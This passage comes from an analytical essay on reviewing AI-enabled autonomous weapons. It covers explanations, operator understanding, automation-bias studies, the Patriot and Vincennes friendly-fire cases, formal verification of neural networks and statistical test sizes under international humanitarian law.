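A single confirmed example can establish that a model has a fault. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 graduate students, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the pictures it relied on, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

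Showing that a model has no such fault is much harder. Suppose engineers retrain the howitzer model on pictures without ruts, make fifty new heat maps, and find the barrel highlighted in every one. If the model still relied on something else in one picture out of fifty, a random sample of fifty would miss it more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The maps also show only where in a picture the model responds. We would expect a highlighted barrel from a model that recognises howitzers, but also from one that recognises any long tube and would strike a crane. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the heat map for why a picture showed a husky looked nearly the same as the map for why it showed a flute.

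People also tend to find the faults they are looking for. In a 2022 study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted false cues in training pictures and tested whether explanation methods would reveal them to someone who didn't know what they were. The methods did badly, especially with cues that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a false cue that the model wasn't using. So an explanation can't establish a fault by itself either, and the testers were right to edit the pictures before saying the munition was unsafe in snow.

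Designers can rule out some faults without explaining the model. If software crops each picture tightly before it reaches the network, the network can't respond to ruts outside the crop. In Shaya's experiments, cropping lowered accuracy on familiar MSTAR scenes only from 99.1% to 98.5%. But those crops were centred on vehicles whose positions were already known. A munition would have to find the vehicle first, perhaps with another network that responds to ruts.

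### Does the law require an explanation?

*Algorithmic fog of war*, an article in the *Journal of Future Robot Life*, argues that explanations can serve as evidence in a legal review, at least to some extent. Armies most want AI for complicated and changing surroundings, where nobody can write all the rules by hand, so they turn to learned models that are hard to interpret. Tests can give such a model a reliability figure, but nobody can list every situation in which it might fail, so reviewers need grounds for believing that the figure will hold in the field. The article compares an explanation to a student's working in an exam, which shows whether the student has understood the subject or misread the question. It also points to the duty to deal with violations afterwards, since an army that can't find the cause of a wrongful strike may repeat it with every weapon that runs the same model.

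The article acknowledges that the law of war does not explicitly ban opaque AI and has never required perfect accuracy. It therefore concludes only that using fully opaque AI could put a state in breach of its obligations. Few weapons would be fully opaque. Anyone who can run the howitzer network can cover the ruts and see how its output changes, so the network isn't fully opaque even though nobody can interpret its weights. The article also suggests that a commander would probably need to understand only how inputs affect the weapon's behaviour, and ordinary tests can show much of that.

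Wood argues against treating explainability as a basic requirement. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. For the rest, soldiers who know when a weapon will work and when it won't can use it responsibly without knowing why. He accepts that explanations help engineers design weapons and find faults, but thinks that nobody can usefully check a weapon's explanations before launch. The model's response to each object will depend on its angle, temperature and lighting, among other things. A full list of these factors would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave something out. He also worries that explanations could become a "check box" that makes a weapon seem permissible and weakens the case for training its crew thoroughly. (What operators need to understand is a separate question.)

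Wood's objection is convincing against explaining every future strike in advance. It is weaker against the heat map of the ruts, which revealed one fault that mattered in many strikes and that a reviewer could describe in one sentence. He would probably call this troubleshooting, but legal reviews can begin while engineers are still designing the weapon, so troubleshooting and review overlap. Wood and *Algorithmic fog of war* disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both find explanations most useful during development and neither expects a commander to study the model's workings in the field.

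In his June 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Boothby asks whether an AI process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets, and whether good test results are enough. He leaves both questions open. He also wonders whether several linked systems could form a whole that nobody can explain, and suggests reviewers will need a way to measure how opaque a system is.

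The answer to his first question should be yes, because the rule on directing a weapon concerns what the weapon strikes, not whether anyone can describe its reasoning. Wood compares opaque weapons to combat dogs, whose handlers can't see into their minds but can often predict what they will do. The second question is harder, because the model that relied on ruts also had good test results. Test results are enough only if the tests varied whatever the model depends on. Explanations are one way to find that out, but not the only way, since researchers noticed the fault in the radar recognisers more than ten years before the heat-map study.

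An explanation that exposes a fault also limits what people can later claim not to have foreseen. Before the heat map, a planner might reasonably have relied on the 1% error rate in snow, but a state that has seen the second table can't reasonably do so. As with poor testing, this gives a state some reason not to look. But Shaya's checks on the background take only two extra training runs for each set of test conditions. A state that could have run them would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the ruts.

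## Must operators understand the weapon, even if it is predictable?

Suppose testers have found that the howitzer model mistakes one make of mobile crane for a howitzer every time, and have described the fault on page 140 of a trial report. A captain who has never seen the report launches the munitions over a valley where builders are using six of those cranes to repair a bridge. The testers could have predicted that the munitions would strike all six cranes, but the captain, who decided on the attack, could not.

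Holland Michel treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. In this case, more tests would make the munition more predictable to its engineers, but the captain would understand it no better.

### What Article 57 requires of the person who decides

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I requires planners to verify targets and take precautions, but doesn't specify how they should learn what their weapon will do. They might have to understand the weapon themselves, or they might be allowed to rely on other people's test results and instructions.

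The best argument for requiring operators to understand the weapon themselves is that civilian harm depends on both the weapon and the place. Before launch, someone has to combine what the testers know about the fault with what the captain knows about the bridge, and the treaty gives that job to whoever plans or decides on the attack. If the captain knows only that the munition mistakes 1% of other vehicles for howitzers, he will expect about two wrong strikes among 190 vehicles. But if six of them are cranes, all of which it mistakes for howitzers, and the 1% rate holds for the rest, there will be about eight.

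However, armies have always left some of this understanding to specialists. Gunners aim with firing tables that other people compiled from trials, and nobody expects them to calculate air resistance. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and test figures are usually better evidence than an officer's own experience. If the munition misjudges 1% of vehicles, a crew that has watched it examine 50 others has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of having seen no mistakes, and may conclude that it doesn't make any. Wood also argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon works, but not why.

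But a firing table also lists the facts gunners have to supply, such as the range and the wind. A captain given only an error rate wouldn't know to look for cranes. The most sensible reading is that planners may leave it to others to take the measurements and explain faults, but must still know what the weapon tends to strike, where the test figures hold and what to check before launch. In the captain's case, one line in the instructions forbidding launches near that make of crane would have been enough.

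### What the Geneva text asked for

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS covered both engineers' and operators' knowledge of a weapon. It said that states should use realistic testing, along with guidance, training and instructions for commanders and operators, to ensure that people understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations" in its expected use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. To reduce the risk of unintended attacks, states should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and can't do. Another paragraph dealt with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite evidence that it is wrong. All these provisions used "should", and none specified how much an operator must understand.

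The report the group adopted in September 2026 seems to keep some form of the requirement that people understand the weapon, but the wording on interfaces, training and automation bias may have changed.

### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it identified targets by rules that engineers had written rather than by machine learning. Its mistakes are still relevant because somebody who knew those rules could have predicted at least one mistake.

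Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

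The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

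Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused mainly on generic threats, not on the threat from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also knew little about what else was in the air, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their IFF equipment lacked the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning.

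Anyone who had compared the computer's criteria with the standard approach to the airfield could have predicted this kind of false alarm. If the crew had known about it, they would have had a reason to use more of their minute. Waiting would still have been dangerous, because a real missile might have killed them.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, along with the crew's training and the computer's criteria. The crew shot down the jet despite following their instructions, which weakens the case for letting operators rely on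 instructions alone.

Patriots were involved in two other friendly-fire incidents. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and attacked it, but nobody died. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the radar had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew were ordered to make their launchers ready, and when they did, the system fired immediately because it was in automatic mode. If that account is right, the crew probably didn't realise that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

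In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (CSET, 2024) that the board criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default because crews would have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. But in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target.

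### Why the Aegis crew made the opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships, and both systems can fire without a human command. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army's training and guidance encouraged crews to trust the Patriot, while the Navy preferred human decisions and had several sailors help identify each aircraft.

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner took off from Iran. Aegis correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people.

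The comparison doesn't show which service had the safer approach, because the two systems faced different threats and there were only a few accidents. We also don't know how sceptical the Vincennes crew had been trained to be, since the Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warns that IFF may malfunction, but it also tells sailors who are short of time to assume that an aircraft without a correct reply is an enemy, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

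The Vincennes case shows that a better model may not help, because the computer's identification was already right and the crew failed to use it.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still being tested.

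When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people rely on it more. However, participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so switching may sometimes have been wise.

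In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

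The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates distrust. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answers.

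Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. This matters for planners who rely on test figures, because test evidence can guide a decision only if the decision-maker pays attention to it.

The experiment doesn't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the practice task. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also cites mixed evidence on experience. In one study, inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but in another, experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. The West Point study couldn't test for such misses, and it didn't test whether people launch an autonomous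 weapon too readily. For the howitzer munition, automation bias would matter most at launch, because nobody approves its individual strikes.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation might help an operator notice that the machine is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from case descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps of the X-rays were added as explanations. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The difference between those two drops could easily have been due to chance. The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, but this did little to stop clinicians from following its bad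 advice.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021. Their participants judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants were no more accurate with explanations than with only the model's answer and its confidence.

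Explanations did help the StarCraft players in DARPA's programme, so the effect depends on the task. But a drone operator with ten seconds to approve a target is in a worse position to judge an explanation than a clinician with an X-ray. Wood warns that soldiers who have often seen a system perform well may start to treat its explanations as justifications for attacking.

### Using judgement with an opaque weapon

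*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that soldiers can use a system responsibly even if nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs. Experienced people often notice what matters in a situation without following a rule, and they can apply this ability to the system itself. They get to know it much as a handler gets to know a dog, and learn to recognise when it is near its limits.

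They also regard judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander should consider deploying an opaque system only if she would otherwise be too overloaded to make sound decisions, and if simpler systems or subordinates can't relieve her. For example, she might let a system intercept incoming missiles and drones while she makes the other decisions herself. She shouldn't deploy an opaque system at all without a minimal understanding of what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. If she understands only a little, she should set tight limits on where and for how long it operates.

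The requirement of minimal understanding fits Article 57 well and would have stopped the captain. The appeal to intuition is less convincing for rare errors. People learn to judge a dog by seeing what it does every day, but a crew may never find out what a distant munition struck, and even 50 observed passes would usually not reveal a 1% fault. Because every munition carries the same model, the crew could get to know it in a simulator, but only if the simulator includes the cranes.

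An overloaded commander may also struggle to tell how impaired her judgement is. Wood and Rebera's partial answer is that superiors should withhold opaque systems from people who can't assess their own limits. But superiors would need a way to identify those people, and Wood and Rebera think that many of the relevant qualities can't be quantified.

### Interfaces, training and honest confidence displays

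Improving the model can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an operator has to approve each of the howitzer model's targets. The model wrongly flags 1.9 vehicles per search, and the operator catches 70% of these mistakes, leaving

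1.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.57

wrong strikes. Engineers then halve the model's error rate, but the operator gets used to its being right and catches only 30%. That leaves

0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67

so the better model produces more wrong strikes. The catch rates are invented, and a large enough improvement in the model would outweigh the loss of attention. But testers need to measure the operator and the model together to know which effect is larger.

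Interface research could address this. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. This worked better than simple explanations, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Thinking first also takes time, which a drone operator may have but a Patriot crew may not. The Patriot's display could have helped its crew more quickly with a note beside the missile symbol saying that a descending aircraft without IFF would look the same.

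Too much information can make it harder for operators to understand a situation. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report gives this as an example of poor interface design causing highly trained people to fail.

A confidence display should show a probability that is accurate for the area of the attack, and should indicate when no test data exist for that terrain. Even an accurate display may not be enough. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but didn't improve the accuracy of the decisions they made with its help. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, such as the radio report about children on a bus.

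Training should cover the system's false alarms, which the Patriot crews' training had neglected, as well as enemy threats. It should also be updated when the software changes. A new version of the munition that no longer strikes cranes might strike drilling rigs instead, and a crew who knew the old version well would still be watching for cranes. Before two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing hadn't adequately told pilots about a new flight-control system. The 2024 report recommends qualification standards for users, with requalification where appropriate.

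The crew of a fully autonomous munition has nothing to approve after launch, so these measures have to work during planning. Planning software could compare the model's known mistakes with recent pictures of the search area and warn the captain about the six cranes. Reviewers could also test the crew's understanding by asking what the munition would strike in each of 100 scenes and comparing their answers with the model's output. A crew who knew only the average error rate would do badly on the scenes with cranes, even if the model was accurate elsewhere.

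## What can be proved or tested before a weapon is fielded?

A crew can learn about a weapon only what engineers have already found out, mostly by running the model on examples. These tests don't show what the model will do with inputs the engineers didn't try. For some networks, engineers can also prove that no input in a stated range leads to a stated error. This is called formal verification, and it works well for networks that take in a few known quantities, such as distance and speed, but much less well for networks that take in pictures.

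### Proving something about every input

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. Sometimes it runs out of time before it either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none.

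Nobody can try every input, because even a single distance can take endlessly many values. Verifiers therefore calculate with ranges. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input, x, and two units in the middle:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

output = h₁ + h₂

Many real networks are built from units like these, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose x is a drone's position in kilometres to the right of its planned route, with negative values meaning it is to the left. The output is then the drone's distance from the route, whichever side it is on. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

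With x in that range, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these limits, called interval bounds, puts the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The bounds are loose because they allow h₁ and h₂ both to be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The verifier can tighten them by splitting the range at 0. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed x, so the property holds.

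In a network with 300 such units, splitting on every one could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of these by tightening the ranges after each split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for their program to settle the rest.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes in five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

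Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft. Katz and colleagues pointed out that this couldn't rule out faults in encounters that weren't simulated, so they wrote down ten properties to prove instead. One was that the network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Their program proved this for one network in a little over five hours. Another property took about four and a half days to prove for 41 of the networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

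Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The programs proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

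A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but not whether the network or the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues had expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, but this was false for 35 networks. They later decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A legal reviewer who receives a list of proved properties would therefore need to know who chose them, and whether anyone dropped a property after the network failed it.

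### What the 2026 tools can prove about pictures

The competition also included networks that classify images. These are some of the results of the winning program, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Property | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor-object classifiers | The label stays the same when the camera moves or turns very slightly | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small object detector | At least one detection of the object survives small changes to the pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
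| Small vision transformers | The label survives any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel's brightness | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | The label survives brightness changes of five different sizes | 45 | 0 | 36 |

These tools can sometimes handle large networks, since VGG16 has 138 million weights. The bigger limitation is the range of inputs tested. In the indoor test, "very slightly" meant movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a loitering munition may fly hundreds of metres while it examines a vehicle. The object detector is the closest of these to what a munition would use, but its pictures were only 52 pixels wide. The competition's queries also aren't a random sample of useful properties, because the people who proposed them often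 filtered out the easy ones.

Engineers summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a stated size would alter the label. On a standard collection of small photographs, one network trained for this purpose labelled 84% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66% for brightness changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, which is less than a passing cloud can cause, labelled only 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%.

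Each of these certificates covers one picture and its close neighbours. For a new picture taken in flight, the weapon would have to run the verifier again, and in these experiments 5% of the queries were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds. A cheaper method, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label. If σ is the amount of noise and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that label, the result cannot change for any alteration smaller than

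σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58. Spread evenly over 50,000 pixels, that allows each one to change by 0.58/√50,000 ≈ 0.0026 of the full brightness range, which is less than 1/255.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another leading program gave 94. On the vision transformers, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner proved only 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this test may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples. Rounding is another problem, because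 many proofs assume exact arithmetic and a weapon's computer rounds its results. The competition's organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check, and a reviewer would have good reason to insist on this.

### Why nobody can write down a bus

A reviewer would most like proof that the model never classifies a bus as a howitzer. To state that property, engineers would have to specify the set of all pictures of buses. A grid of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different pictures. Some of them show buses, but nobody has a formula that picks those out. Such a formula would itself be a perfect bus detector, so nobody who had it would need the network.

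When engineers can't state a requirement precisely enough to prove it, they can substitute one that they can. For example, they might take 1,000 photographs of buses and prove that the system never classifies slightly altered versions as howitzers. But turning a bus by a few degrees changes thousands of pixels by far more than the proofs allow.

A more sophisticated substitute uses a second network to generate images. In one part of the competition, a network distorted handwritten digits in realistic ways, and verifiers tried to prove that a classifier would classify every distorted version correctly. They succeeded in 64 of 72 cases and found counterexamples in the other eight. In principle, engineers could train a network to generate images of buses from every angle and prove that the howitzer model never flags any of them. They would still have to test whether real buses look enough like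 the generated images for the proof to apply to them.

"Never fire outside this area" is much easier to state because it concerns coordinates. Suppose the munition may dive only at targets whose estimated position is at least 300 metres inside the boundary of the search area. If the estimate is never off by more than 100 metres, and the munition never lands more than 150 metres from its aim point, every impact is at least

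300 − 100 − 150 = 50 metres

inside the boundary, whatever the network mistook for a howitzer. (In practice, engineers would usually prove this about a separate monitor and not about the network.) This helps to answer the legal question about limiting a weapon's effects. But an enemy who sends out false GPS signals may break the assumption about the 100 metres. The proof also has no bearing on whether a vehicle inside the boundary is a lawful target.

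### How many tests are enough?

For recognition, then, testers have to rely mainly on samples. Suppose they show the model n vehicles that aren't howitzers and it flags none of them. If its true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, they need that chance to be no more than 5%, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

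| False-alarm rate to rule out | Vehicles needed, with no false alarms | Average wrong strikes among 190 other vehicles at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.19 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.02 |

The 95% means that a model with a false-alarm rate of p or more would do this well at most one time in twenty. A planner should still allow for mistakes after a clean test. After 299 vehicles without a false alarm, the true rate could easily be 0.5%, or about one wrong strike per search.

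Good models often fail a test that allows no mistakes. A model that raises false alarms on 0.5% of vehicles would get through 299 vehicles without one only about 22% of the time. Testers can instead allow one false alarm in 473 vehicles, or two in 628, and support the same claim, as long as they choose the test size and limit before seeing the results. If developers kept adjusting a model whose false alarm rate stayed at 1%, and tested each version on 299 new vehicles, they would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

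### What "independent" and "representative" hide

The formula assumes that trials are independent, so showing a frozen model the same picture again doesn't count as another trial. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 video frames, 100 from each of 30 vehicles. If the frames were independent, testers could claim an error rate below 0.1%. But if the model tends to get a vehicle right in all its frames or wrong in all of them, the testers effectively have only 30 trials and can claim only that the rate is below about 9.5%.

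The formula is also valid only if the test vehicles are a random sample of those the munition will meet. Nobody can draw that sample before the war, so testers use whatever vehicles they can get. If one vehicle in 200 at the test sites is a crane of the kind the model always mistakes for a howitzer, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of including none. The testers would then report an error rate below 1%, but in the valley with six of those cranes among 190 vehicles, the rate would be at least 3%.

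They could test each kind of vehicle separately in each setting. With 10 kinds of vehicle, four terrains and three types of weather, that makes 120 combinations, and ruling out a 1% rate in every one would take

120 × 299 = 35,880

clean trials. Few armies could stage that many with real vehicles. Even then, testers would have covered only the kinds they had thought of. *Science of Safe AI* lists the labour of labelling test data, the lack of adequate measures of coverage and poor resemblance to real use among the weaknesses of testing and simulation.

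A reviewer should therefore ask how testers chose the vehicles before asking how many there were. A smaller trial in the desert where the weapon will be used, with the vehicles people drive there, may be better evidence than 30,000 pictures from a proving ground.

### Test policy in the United States

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, still appears to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the directive's definitions, and Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 definition in November.

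The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. Developers have to show that a weapon will work as anticipated against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon should also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These requirements match the legal questions fairly well, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Programme managers and testers have to choose those for each weapon.

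The Pentagon added more detailed guidance in December 2024, when it issued one manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on checking simulations before relying on their results. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Rules on independent testing will be less effective if too few independent testers remain to apply them.

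The guidance was partly a response to an older problem. A 2023 study by the US National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of this work.

The tests may soon matter more. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that future warfare may be so fast that it requires fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that humans remain in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, testers working in the field will have to find the mistakes that a person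 approving each target might have caught.

### Should simulations be realistic?

Simulation is the obvious way to run 35,880 trials. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS included a request for states to test autonomous weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By 2 September 2026 the chair's draft no longer included the word "realistic", and the United Nations transcripts record an argument about whether to restore it.

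Mexico wanted the reference to simulation restored, arguing that tests should reflect how unpredictable real combat is. Australia argued that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform the judgement they need to use it lawfully. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom asked whether simulation was always necessary, since developers can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means, and proposed adding "when necessary". That seems reasonable, because a state that has thoroughly tested a munition in the desert conditions where it will be used may have little to gain from simulating them too.

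The ICRC suggested wording based on how representative the tests are, which Mexico, Singapore and Panama could accept. Utrecht University and APILS objected that the draft had also dropped "variable" before "environments", so a state could satisfy it by testing in a narrow range of places unlike those where it would use the weapon. They proposed "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method.

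"Representative" is a better word than "realistic" because a simulation can render dust and shadows perfectly and still contain no cranes, which would make its error rate misleading. A less realistic simulation with the right mix of vehicles might give a better forecast, provided that testers had checked the model's errors in it against a sample of real pictures. The transcripts don't show which wording remained after the final overnight talks.

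### When a changed weapon needs new evidence

All of this evidence applies only to one set of weights. Once developers retrain the model, the old proofs no longer apply, and the old test results show only how the previous version behaved. Compressing the model to run on a smaller computer, or installing a different camera, can have the same effect.

Engineers can repeat proofs relatively quickly when a network changes. At 116 seconds each, they could rerun all 186 ACAS Xu queries on a new set of networks in about six hours. The competition's new format for writing properties also allows one property to refer to several networks, so for small networks, engineers might be able to prove that a new version's answers stay close to the old one's throughout a stated range.

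Field trials are harder to repeat. Testers can run the new version on stored pictures from the old trials, but if developers used those pictures to fix the crane fault, good results on them prove little. Testers need some pictures the developers have never seen.

Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, including when machine learning causes the change. The Geneva drafts varied on whether lawyers must also review the changed weapon again. The December 2025 text called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects. During the September debate, Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the word "substantial". The United Kingdom proposed "material impact", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers, and Mozambique also thought "material"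 would be clearer. Ukraine opposed merging the paragraph on modifications with the one on new weapons, because it considered a separate rule an important safeguard.

Whichever adjective states choose, someone has to measure the impact of a change, and the average error rate is a poor way to do it. Suppose the old and new versions each wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 stored pictures, but the old version's mistakes are all cranes and the new version's are all drilling rigs. The error rate is the same, but the versions disagree about 20 pictures, and the change is plainly material to a planner whose search area includes an oil field. Reviewers should compare the two versions picture by picture and identify which kinds of vehicle account for the differences.

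This comparison also solves a practical problem with the British threshold, which is that nobody can tell whether a change is material until they have tested it. A state could require tests after every change, and a new legal review only when the results cross limits that its lawyers set beforehand. American regulators already allow something similar for medical software. A manufacturer can get approval for a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. For the munition, the plan would need separate limits for ambulances, buses and other vehicles whose occupants the law protects, since an overall limit could hide worse results for any one of them.

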